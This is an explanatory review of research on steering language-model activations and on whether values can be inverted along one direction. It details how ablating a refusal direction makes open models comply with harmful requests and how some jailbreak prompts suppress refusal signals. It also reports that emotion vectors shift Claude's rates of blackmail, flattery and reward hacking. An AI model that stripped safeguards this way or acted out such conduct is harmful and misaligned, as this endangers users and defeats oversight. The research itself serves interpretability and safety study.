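# How easily can a language model's learned values be inverted along a single internal direction?

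## What would it mean to invert a value along one direction?

Developers make a large language model by training a neural network to predict text, then training it further until it behaves as an assistant that answers helpfully, declines some requests and, when offered two tasks, reliably picks one over the other. People often call these dispositions the model's values, though they mean different things by the word. Since about 2023, researchers have learned to change some of these dispositions without retraining the model, by altering the numbers that pass between the network's layers while it runs. They often alter these numbers along a single direction in a space of thousands of dimensions.

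If one direction carries a model's aversion to harm, reversing its sign might turn the aversion into a liking for harm, make the model indifferent, or leave it unable to write a sensible sentence. Telling these outcomes apart requires knowing what a direction is, what researchers can do to it, and what they mean by a value.

### Directions in the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer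 deletes it. No single coordinate has a special role, because the model would behave the same if the whole space were rotated along with the matrices that interact with it. Researchers therefore look for a concept as a direction, a unit vector r that may point anywhere. The projection r·h is a single number that measures how far an activation h (the vector at some token and layer) lies along r.

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts correspond to such directions. Its best-known precursor is a pattern in the word vectors of 2013, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features this way, is false, since some language models represent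 the days of the week on a circle. The weak form, that they represent some features this way, is nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of texts. This is sensible for values too, because a "harm direction" is specific to a model, a layer and the prompts used to find it.

For inversion, the negative half of the line matters most, but training may not have given that half a meaning. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) state the usual reading, that a positive coefficient means the concept is present and a negative one means its negation or opposite, "when applicable". Some concepts have a clear opposite, as with grammatical number, where a noun that is not singular is plural. Others have none, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for which researchers found a feature in Claude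 3 Sonnet. Moral concepts fall in between. The negative side of "cruel" could be kindness, or it could be text in which cruelty never comes up.

### Finding a direction

The simplest way to find such a direction is to take the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and averages the activations within each set to get μ₁ and μ₀. The researcher then subtracts μ₀ from μ₁ and scales the result to length one: r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/‖μ₁ − μ₀‖.

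The alternative is a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activation h, p = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The trained weights w, scaled to length one, are the direction. A probe can also predict a quantity. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to score how much each model favoured each task, and fitted a probe to those scores. They call its weights the preference vector.

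Taking the difference between class averages and training a probe often give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the similarity was 0.99 on a Llama model and 0.98 on a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 on Llama and 0.80 on Qwen, whose honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. When classes overlap, training tilts the probe away from the line between the averages because this improves accuracy. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) treats the two methods as ends of one family, in which directions that correct more for variation within each class are more like a probe. There is some reason to prefer the difference in means for interventions. *The Geometry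 of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that difference-in-means directions classified true and false statements about as well as other probes but had more causal influence on what the model wrote.

Either recipe can find a direction that tracks the wrong property. Karlekar and colleagues built training sets in which 95% of the harmful prompts used role-play or disguise and 95% of the harmless ones were direct. A difference-in-means direction from a small Gemma model then sorted new prompts of the same mix with 94.7% accuracy. Swapping the styles cut accuracy to 44.0%. On a grammatical task with the same design, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.0% in GPT-2, so that direction had tracked sentence structure almost exclusively, and reversing it would have reversed the wrong property. Karlekar and colleagues' own method fits one component shared by all contexts and a separate one for each context.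 Its shared component still scored 81.5% on the swapped harm prompts, so part of the problem comes from the data and the fitting.

A probe can also decode information that the model doesn't use. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested directions that predict when a model will abandon its answer. One direction had a probe score of 0.632, convincingly above chance, yet removing it changed nothing. Removing one that scored 0.710 also had no effect, while removing one that scored 0.778 cut the rate of abandoned answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but a statistically significant probe score is weak evidence that changing a direction will change the model's behavior.

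### Four operations, and only one that reverses

Researchers first tried adding a vector to a model's activations. In 2023 experiments on GPT-2-XL, they took the model's activations for the word "Love", subtracted those for "Hate", multiplied the difference by five and added it at an early layer while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". This changed the continuation from insults to praise without any training. Lee and colleagues list the work among the supporting evidence for linear representations. However, adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" produced rather unloving text, and the researchers spent an hour trying to find a vector that made the model write in French without success.

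Later work uses mainly these operations on an activation h, with a unit direction r and a chosen strength c:

- addition: h + c·r
- subtraction: h − c·r
- ablation: h − (r·h)r
- reflection: h − 2(r·h)r

Addition and subtraction are forms of steering that move every activation by the same amount. Ablation removes each activation's component along r. Reflection subtracts that component twice, which reverses its sign, so some papers call it double ablation.

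A two-dimensional example with direction r = (0.6, 0.8) and activation h = (5, 0) shows how ablation, reflection and subtracting a fixed vector differ. The projection of h onto r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. Ablation subtracts 3r = (1.8, 2.4) and gives (3.2, −2.4), which has projection 0 and length 4, down from 5. Reflection subtracts 6r = (3.6, 4.8) and gives (1.4, −4.8), which has projection −3 and length 5. Subtracting 4r gives (2.6, −3.2), which has projection −1, a mild reversal. But subtracting 4r from every activation lowers each projection by 4, so projections that were already negative become more negative instead of reversing.

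| Projection before | After adding 4r | After subtracting 4r | After ablation | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| 3 | 7 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 1 | −7 | 0 | 3 |

Subtracting 4r leaves a projection of 6 positive and makes a negative projection more negative. More importantly, it preserves the order of the projections. If the projection measured the model's estimate of how good each option is, subtracting 4r from every option would lower all the estimates but leave the best option on top. Ablation would make the estimates equal, and only reflection would reverse the ranking. Because later layers are not linear, a uniform shift can still matter a great deal. For example, if a behaviour starts only above a certain projection, subtraction can switch it off, but that is different from reversing a preference. Gilg and colleagues avoid a uniform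 shift by adding the preference vector on the tokens of one task and subtracting it on the tokens of the other, which moves the two options relative to each other.

Reflection does nothing to an activation whose projection is zero, so it cannot create a value, or an anti-value, where the model represents neither. Reflecting twice restores the original activation, whereas a second ablation changes nothing. Reflecting the whole stream after every layer therefore flips the early layers' contributions back and forth, and the result depends on where the flipping stops. The result also depends on the choice of zero. The formula that Karlekar and colleagues give subtracts a baseline b from the activation before measuring the projection. If neutral text sits at 2 rather than at 0, an activation at 3 is slightly positive, and its mirror image about neutral is 1. Reflection about zero sends it to −3,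 five units below neutral.

The sign flip predates the current interest in values. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) used it to test how BERT, an earlier language model, handles grammar. In a sentence such as "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" must agree with "skater". They found eight directions that separate words inside a relative clause from words outside it, and set the signs so that the verb counted as inside. If the model used this information as English grammar requires, the verb should then agree with "officers". All layers encoded the boundary, but only the middle layers used it as expected. Ravfogel and colleagues described each sign change as a mirror image, but they also multiplied the altered components by four, which makes their intervention stronger than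 a plain reflection.

Later methods used the same geometry for a different purpose. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) reflects undesirable activations across a probe's boundary and then rotates them, without changing their length. *Angular Steering* (2025) treats both addition and ablation as special cases of rotation within a plane.

These operations also test different things. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) explains that adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while ablating it tests whether it is necessary. If ablation doesn't change the behaviour, the result is hard to interpret, because several features may produce the same behaviour. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a model's default character, reports that ablating one feature rarely changed the associated behaviour, while steering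 along the same feature made it obvious.

### Gates, evaluations and characters

In this literature, "values" refers to at least three things, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

A behavioural gate controls whether a model does something. Refusal is the standard example, since a chat model either declines a request or complies with it. Turning off refusal makes the model comply with harmful requests, but it doesn't make the model seek out harm or choose harmful tasks over harmless ones.

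An internal evaluation represents how favourable something is. Gilg and colleagues distinguish it from a description. For example, a model may represent an ice cream as cold (a description) or as good (an evaluation). They argue that an evaluative direction must predict what the model prefers, its reading must shift when the model's evaluation of the same task shifts, and steering along it must change what the model chooses. Inversion has its clearest meaning for evaluations, because they rank options and a ranking can be reversed.

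A character trait belongs to the persona, the character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues take the helpful assistant to be the default persona, and a prompt can replace it with another, including an evil one. Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful data, is largely a question about personas. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) study something close to traits, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which include benevolence and power. They compute a direction for each value by subtracting the average activation over responses that do not express it from the average over responses that do. The low end of the benevolence direction therefore represents the absence of benevolence, which is very different from malice. They also extract separate directions for values the model expresses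 unprompted and values it is instructed to express. These overlap only partly, so a model may have two benevolence directions, depending on how the benevolence is elicited.

A model can change in one of these senses without changing in another. For example, it might stop refusing harmful requests but still prefer harmless tasks, or play a villain in a story but still decline to give dangerous instructions.

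### What would count as inversion

A wholesale inversion has to pass several tests, and a result that passes only some of them deserves a weaker name.

To invert a value, an intervention along one direction must reverse the model's choices. Suppose a model picks the harmless task over the harmful one 95 times in 100. An intervention that lowers this to 50 has removed the preference, while one that lowers it to 5 has reversed it. If the value is inverted, scores before and after the intervention should have a strong negative correlation across many tasks, whereas indifference would give a correlation near zero. The experiment also has to rule out other explanations. For example, a damaged model that always picks the first task would also score 50. Gilg and colleagues run every pair in both orders to guard against order effects.

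The reversal should also extend to domains unrelated to the texts used to find the direction. If the researcher used violent requests, the model's honesty, fairness or medical advice should change too. The accuracy collapses that Karlekar and colleagues measured show why this matters, since a direction can perform very well on the kind of data used to find it and still track an accidental feature of that data.

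The output must stay coherent. Incoherent text is no longer kind or honest, so a careless scorer could count it as a successful inversion. Han and colleagues found that as they raised the steering strength, the model expressed the target value more but did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They chose the highest strength that lowered the MMLU score by less than five points. Ablation carries a similar risk, even though it has no strength to set. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that removing a component from an activation isn't guaranteed to leave a meaningful activation, and reports that one model produced nonsense after ablation.

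Intervening on a random direction must fail to produce the same effect. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), ablating the fitted direction removed most answers of a derailing type, leaving 9 in one half of the experiment and 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in the first half but did not change the behaviour. This is good evidence that the fitted direction matters, but the random control has a limitation for both ablation and reflection. A random direction in a 5,120-dimensional stream holds on average 1/5,120 of an activation's squared length, about 0.02%, so removing or flipping it barely changes the activation. The fitted direction usually holds far more. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that a random control of this kind in its own experiment cannot separate the effect of "this direction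 in particular" from that of "a direction the model measurably uses". A better control would be a direction that is unrelated to the value but that the model uses about as much. The problem is smaller for addition, because adding a random vector of equal length moves the activation just as far.

Finally, the change should last once someone has written it into the weights, the numbers set in training that stay fixed while the model runs. An intervention on activations ends when the person running the model switches it off, but fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, changes the weights. Full fine-tuning can change all of them, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them, which takes far less compute. Anyone can use either method when a developer publishes a model's weights, as the makers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma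 do. Someone can also make an ablation permanent by directly editing the matrices that feed the residual stream. However, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that further training can bring back the suppressed behaviour even though the edit stays in place.

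## Does removing the refusal direction change a model's values?

The idea that one direction can control a model's safety behaviour comes largely from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a refusal direction by subtracting its mean activations on harmless requests from its mean activations on harmful ones. Ablating this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B with the direction added refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

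How much refusal disappears depends on the model and its instructions. Chat models usually run with a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and comes before the conversation. Arditi and colleagues gave six models 159 harmful requests and used a classifier to count the harmful answers.

| Model | Harmful answers, unaltered | After ablation, with default system prompt | After ablation, without system prompt |
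|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

After the refusal direction was removed, the Qwen models gave harmful answers to 74.8% to 84.3% of requests, with or without the system prompt. Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to only 4.4% with its system prompt. That prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its wording doesn't fully explain the gap. Even in the work that established the single direction, some models could apparently still refuse in another way.

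Removing the direction had little effect on general ability. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on tests of broad knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by −1.4 to +1.5 points. This matters because a broken model would also stop refusing. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. All five models lost 1.0 to 3.5 points on it. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

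The result also extends beyond transformers. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that the refusal signal from a transformer still controls refusal when a rotation maps it into Falcon-Mamba, a recurrent model.

### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and left open what the direction means. It could represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. Later work has questioned whether there is only one such direction.

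Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that make refusal steadily more likely as more of the direction is added, and that, when ablated, make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. They found cones of such directions. Each cone is built from perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N and contains every nonzero mixture λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N with no negative weights. With two vectors, for example, the cone includes 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ but not 0.6b₁ − 0.8b₂. Wollschläger and colleagues excluded negative weights because these might work against refusal.

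All the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models tested had cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions, though more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the dimension rose, especially in small models. If ablating any single direction in the cone is enough to get an answer, the extra dimensions do not make refusal harder to remove.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one refusal direction, the model's activations in later layers lined up less with a second direction perpendicular to it. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to this standard, and ablating each one removed more refusals than ablating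 a random direction. In a small Gemma model, ablating four or more of them together removed more refusals than ablating the ordinary difference-in-means direction. This is decent evidence for several partial mechanisms, but they fitted all the directions to the same target responses, so the mechanisms may overlap more than the cosine similarities indicate.

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of non-compliance in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some concerned harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others covered requests that lacked information, exceeded the model's abilities, or treated it as a person. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and for crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.13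 between a general safety direction and the direction for incomplete requests.

Ablating a safety-derived direction from Gemma removed every refusal in the tests on hate speech and crime, but between 34% and 45% of refusals remained for each of the four kinds unrelated to safety. The model may therefore still decline to describe its childhood even when it helps with a crime. Across Gemma, Llama and Qwen, between 28% and 49% of these other refusals remained in ten of the twelve combinations of model and kind, and fewer remained in the other two. Joad and colleagues chose the test requests by what Gemma refused, so the Llama and Qwen figures are not clean before-and-after comparisons.

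They also looked for a direction common to all 11 kinds of refusal. In their main results, a direction derived from a mixed set of examples removed 87% of refusals in Qwen, 81% in Gemma and 70% in Llama. But those figures come from the best-performing sets. Directions from evenly mixed sets removed only 35% to 46% on average over five random draws. Even the best directions removed 79% to 97% of refusals about harmful or sensitive content but only 41% to 76% of the rest. So the kinds of refusal do have a common part, but it accounts for less than the main figures suggest.

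Adding nearly any of the 11 directions at high strength made the models refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. The directions differed mostly in the reason the models gave. Gemma's refusals all cited its own limitations when the added direction was the one for requests that treat the model as a person, and all cited safety or ethics when it was the one for inappropriate topics. Gemma's warning about yoga is probably the same effect, so a model's stated reason for refusing is poor evidence of how it assessed the request.

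*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals from ignorance with refusals on safety grounds, using 213 closely matched sets of prompts, and finds that they share a dominant direction. Findings from safety refusals carried over to refusals from ignorance better than the reverse. If much the same direction is behind both "I don't know" and "I won't help with that", it is hard to regard that direction as a moral value.

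### Recognising harm and declining to help

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, which makes harmfulness and refusal hard to tell apart. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied the exceptions, which were harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn.

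At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept still resembled the harmful requests it refused. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse, and the same request resembled the accepted ones. The two positions therefore give one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between these directions.

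Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so refusal rates can't show whether the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. When they added the harmfulness direction to a request about baking a cake, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, reversing the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction. This last result suggests that the refusal direction promotes words of refusal, including "No". If it carried a judgement of harm, we would expect the answer to stay "Certainly" when it was added.

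A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, so the test might undermine the claim that this direction controls refusal at all. The researchers replied that the effect may be shallow, and that the direction may mainly make the model produce refusal words. They left open whether models represent declining as anything more than producing those words.

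The evidence for the harmfulness direction is less consistent. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ran a similar test and flipped 33% of replies in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the Llama result disappeared in a rerun with steering of matched size and a random control. Where the effect holds, the model calls a harmful request harmless. This reverses its description of the request but not necessarily its values, because a model that still preferred to avoid harm would also comply if it no longer recognized the harm.

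Zhao and colleagues found that some prompts written to get around refusal weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* likewise describes an early pattern of activity that often survives when an attack has suppressed the final refusal signal. But according to *HARC* (2026), some attacks also suppress the harmfulness signal in the prompt, and it appears only once the model has begun to write its answer.

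A model may refuse an open-ended question but answer a multiple-choice version of it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) compares open-ended and multiple-choice versions of test questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The multiple-choice versions had a similarity below 0.04, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts, and the model answered them correctly about as often as questions it never refused. In Qwen3-8B, the difference in similarity was much weaker and noisier. The topic is equally hazardous in both formats, so refusal must depend on something besides the model's knowledge of the topic, in this case the form of the answer.

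### What happens to moral judgement after ablation

Zhao and colleagues mostly added directions or compared activations, whereas Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction and then measured moral judgement. The ablation clearly damaged moral judgement in Llama-3.1-8B but not in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. In OLMo-3, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the accuracy of moral judgements went from 0.75 to 0.73. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.604, while ablating random directions left it at 0.747.

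His explanation is that the two models base refusal on different information. He first found a moral subspace, a small set of directions that separate moral from neutral text. He then took pairs of matched requests that led to opposite judgements, and swapped parts of their activations to see how far the model's internal signals for refusal and for moral judgement followed. Swapping only the first k directions of a moral basis reproduces some fraction of the effect of the full swap:

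| Moral directions swapped in OLMo-3 | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Moral judgement draws on more of the moral information as k grows, but refusal plateaus early, at about the level a single harm direction can account for. Roughly three quarters of what drives refusal lies outside the 16 directions. In Llama, by contrast, restricting the swap to the moral subspace reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Llama's refusal seems to depend on moral content broadly, which would explain why removing refusal also harms moral judgement.

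This contrast is tentative because the OLMo experiment used only 42 pairs, and the uncertainty interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo also refuses little to start with, so removing its refusal is a mild test. In the same work, Llama refused nine of ten clearly harmful requests, and its judgement suffered. Two models are too few to show whether stronger refusal generally means a closer tie to moral judgement.

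The development of the two abilities is easier to trace in OLMo, because its developer publishes checkpoints from throughout training. The moral subspace had almost its final form by the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text (a cosine similarity of 0.999). Later training rotated it once, by about 40 degrees, and otherwise did not change it. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that developers build refusal almost from scratch on top of an existing moral understanding. That may be too simple, since Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained models already refused fairly often before any chat training.

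### A lost gate or a changed value?

Someone could reasonably say that an ablated model's values have changed. We would not say that a person values honesty if they know theft is wrong but help with any burglary on request. On this view, a value has to influence what an agent does, and a judgement of harm that no longer affects the answer is only knowledge. Llama's damaged moral judgement and the lower TruthfulQA scores also count against a clean separation between refusal and values.

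The TruthfulQA evidence is the weaker of the two. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal directions whose ablation lowered TruthfulQA scores 40% less, on average, than ablating the difference-in-means direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 with the difference-in-means direction, but only to 56.7 with theirs. At least some of the loss therefore comes from imprecise directions and isn't necessary for removing refusal.

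Llama's accuracy on moral judgement fell from 75% to 60%. This drop is harder to explain away, but the model's judgement only weakened. A full reversal would have taken accuracy to about 25%.

Refusal tests don't show whether an ablated model would suggest harmful things unprompted, because the request supplies the harmful goal and the tests measure only whether the model complies. Tests of general ability don't help much either, since a malicious model could still do school mathematics. A good test would look for harmful suggestions in ordinary conversations, or give the model a choice between harmful and harmless tasks. There is little direct evidence. Arditi and colleagues report only preliminary experiments, which suggested that ablation did not change a model's personality or its behaviour outside refusal.

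On balance, ablating the refusal direction is better described as removing a gate than as changing the model's values. Ablation makes a model willing to carry out other people's harmful requests, which is serious for any model whose weights are public, but there is little sign that it gives the model harmful aims of its own. Even if the gate were fully reversed, so that the model refused to give cake recipes but explained how to make bombs, this would not show that the model preferred harm. The gate may still depend partly on an evaluation by the model, since steering its representation of good and bad also changes how often it refuses.

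## What happens when a model's sense of good and bad is pushed the other way?

Psychologists call how pleasant or unpleasant a state is its valence, and language models have internal directions that track something similar in text. Valence looks like a better target for inversion than refusal because both ends of its scale are meaningful. If a model pursues whatever it represents as good, pushing that representation towards bad might reverse its aims, but it might also only make the model's writing gloomier.

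### Emotion vectors and preferences

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, computed vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word. For each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories and subtracted the mean over all emotions, so the "desperate" vector captures how desperate stories differ from emotional stories in general. They then removed components that vary a lot in unemotional text.

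These vectors vary most along an axis from fear and panic to joy and optimism. This axis explains 26% of the variance and correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of valence, or how pleasant the emotions are. A second axis explains 15% and correlates at 0.66 with arousal, or how intense or activated an emotion is. Because most of the variance lies outside the valence axis, reversing valence alone would not turn every emotion into its opposite.

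To test whether the vectors affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between every pair of 64 activities. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. They then steered on the tokens of only half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously chosen over another half the time would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

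These shifts are large, but being trusted and committing fraud are 1,882 points apart. Lowering the first by 303 and raising the second by 212 would still leave a gap of 1,367. This rough calculation suggests that steering can swap the order of activities that Claude rates about equally, but does not come close to making fraud more attractive than being trusted. The vectors in this experiment were already half as long as a typical activation. Both shifts also came from adding a vector, and subtracting the bliss vector is a different operation from adding the hostility vector.

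Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion vectors also influence how often Claude resorts to blackmail, flatters users, or games the scoring of a task instead of doing it (reward hacking). In their account, each vector makes the assistant act as a person with that emotion might. The "desperate" and "calm" vectors are the natural pair to compare, because the first promotes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" and the second makes the word "desperate" less likely. But a desperate person may cheat to reach the same goal they had before, so more cheating would not show that the goal had reversed.

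### Valence, arousal and refusal

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) extracted emotion vectors from 211,225 labelled texts and fitted a valence axis and an arousal axis to them. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the valence axis changed the tone of its writing almost symmetrically. On a five-point scale where ordinary output scored 3.05, the strongest positive steering raised the score by 0.75 and the strongest negative steering lowered it by 0.73.

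Arousal affected refusal more consistently than valence did. At the highest strength, raising arousal cut refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%, and lowering it raised refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests from 20% to 86%. But at that strength, 29% to 71% of outputs broke down under arousal steering, and 84% to 94% did under negative valence steering. At safer strengths, below a quarter of the maximum, refusals of harmful requests ranged only from 82.5% to 90.0%. Qwen3-14B gives cleaner evidence, since its refusals ranged from 67.0% to 95.5% with less than 1% of outputs breaking down.

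Steering Llama toward negative valence did not consistently make it more willing to comply with harmful requests. On XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous, moderate negative steering raised refusals from 8% to 55%, and positive steering lowered them to 2%. The rise in refusals does not fit an inversion of values, which should make a model more willing to do harm. On other tests, the direction of the effect varied. For example, steering in either direction made the model agree less often with a user's opinions about language research.

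Sun and colleagues suggest that much of this effect comes from steering changing how likely particular words are. Typical refusal words, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie towards the unpleasant, low-arousal end of the two axes, so steering in that direction makes them more likely. To test this, they recorded the model's scores for 21 typical refusal and compliance words at the start of each answer and held those scores fixed for the rest of it. Without any steering, this reduced refusals from 86.5% to 26.0%, while fixing the scores of 21 random words had no effect. The result fits Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that the refusal direction promotes refusal words. However, switching off the 500 neurons most closely tied to refusal words lowered refusals by only about 5%, so these neurons don't fully explain how the model produces those words.

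### Is bad the mirror image of good?

Subtracting a direction for good news may not produce the same state as reading bad news. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, tested this in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The prompts came in matched good, bad and neutral versions, such as an acceptance to a PhD programme, a rejection from it, and a neutral email about it. Venkatesh copied activations, one layer at a time, from the good or bad version into the neutral one to find where the news most affected the reply. Bad news had its largest effect 14% to 27% of the way through the network, and good news at 53% to 66%. Bad news may have its effect earlier because words like "rejected" are easy to recognize without much context.

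Venkatesh then took the difference in means between good-news and neutral prompts and steered with it on 50 unrelated neutral sentences.

| Model | Shifted positive at strength +10 | Shifted negative at strength −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen 3B | 92% | 84% |

Steering works in both directions, though less reliably towards the negative. The score behind these percentages compares the probability of words like "congratulations" and "wonderful" with that of "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry". All of the second group except "sorry" are neutral, so a prompt could count as shifted negative because the model had become indifferent. Venkatesh repeated the comparison of good and bad news with plainly negative words such as "sadly", and the result held, but did not repeat the steering tests with those words.

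Adding a separate direction built from bad news had a weak effect in the two Qwen models and a strongly inverted effect in Llama. So these small models don't represent misery and joy as opposite ends of a single direction, and subtracting the "good" direction is a poor substitute for adding the "bad" one.

### Choosing between two meaningless zones

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether valence affects what a model pursues after steering stops, a question the results above leave mostly open. They used a choice with no right answer. A model "visited" two places with meaningless labels, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each and described its experience every time. Berg and Kaiser steered along a valence direction during the visits to one zone and left the visits to the other unsteered. They then switched the steering off and asked the model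 where it wanted to continue.

The valence direction is the difference in means between passages about states such as contentment or relief and passages about states such as dread or weariness. In OLMo-2-32B, the model studied most closely, positive steering made the steered zone more popular and negative steering made it less popular. The simplest explanation is that the model was responding to the text it had written. Under negative steering it described flickering lights and air "thick with dread", which would give any reader a reason to prefer the other zone.

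Steering changes both the text and the KV cache, where a transformer stores intermediate results from earlier tokens for use in processing later ones. To separate these two effects, Berg and Kaiser measured each choice by its margin, m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone), first with the original cache and then with a cache rebuilt from the same text without steering. The second margin gives the effect of the words, which they call the text channel. Any difference between the two margins must come from the cache, and they call this the hidden-state channel. For example, if the steered zone has a 60% chance against 40% with the original cache (a margin of 0.41) and each zone has a 50% chance with the rebuilt one (a margin of zero), the whole effect comes from the hidden state.

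Both channels influenced OLMo's choices, and higher doses had larger effects. Berg and Kaiser also ran a stricter version in which the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. They steered only while rebuilding the cache, so the visible text was identical in every condition. The hidden-state effect was about as large as before, and it appeared even when the descriptions were empty and the cache held little beyond the zone's name.

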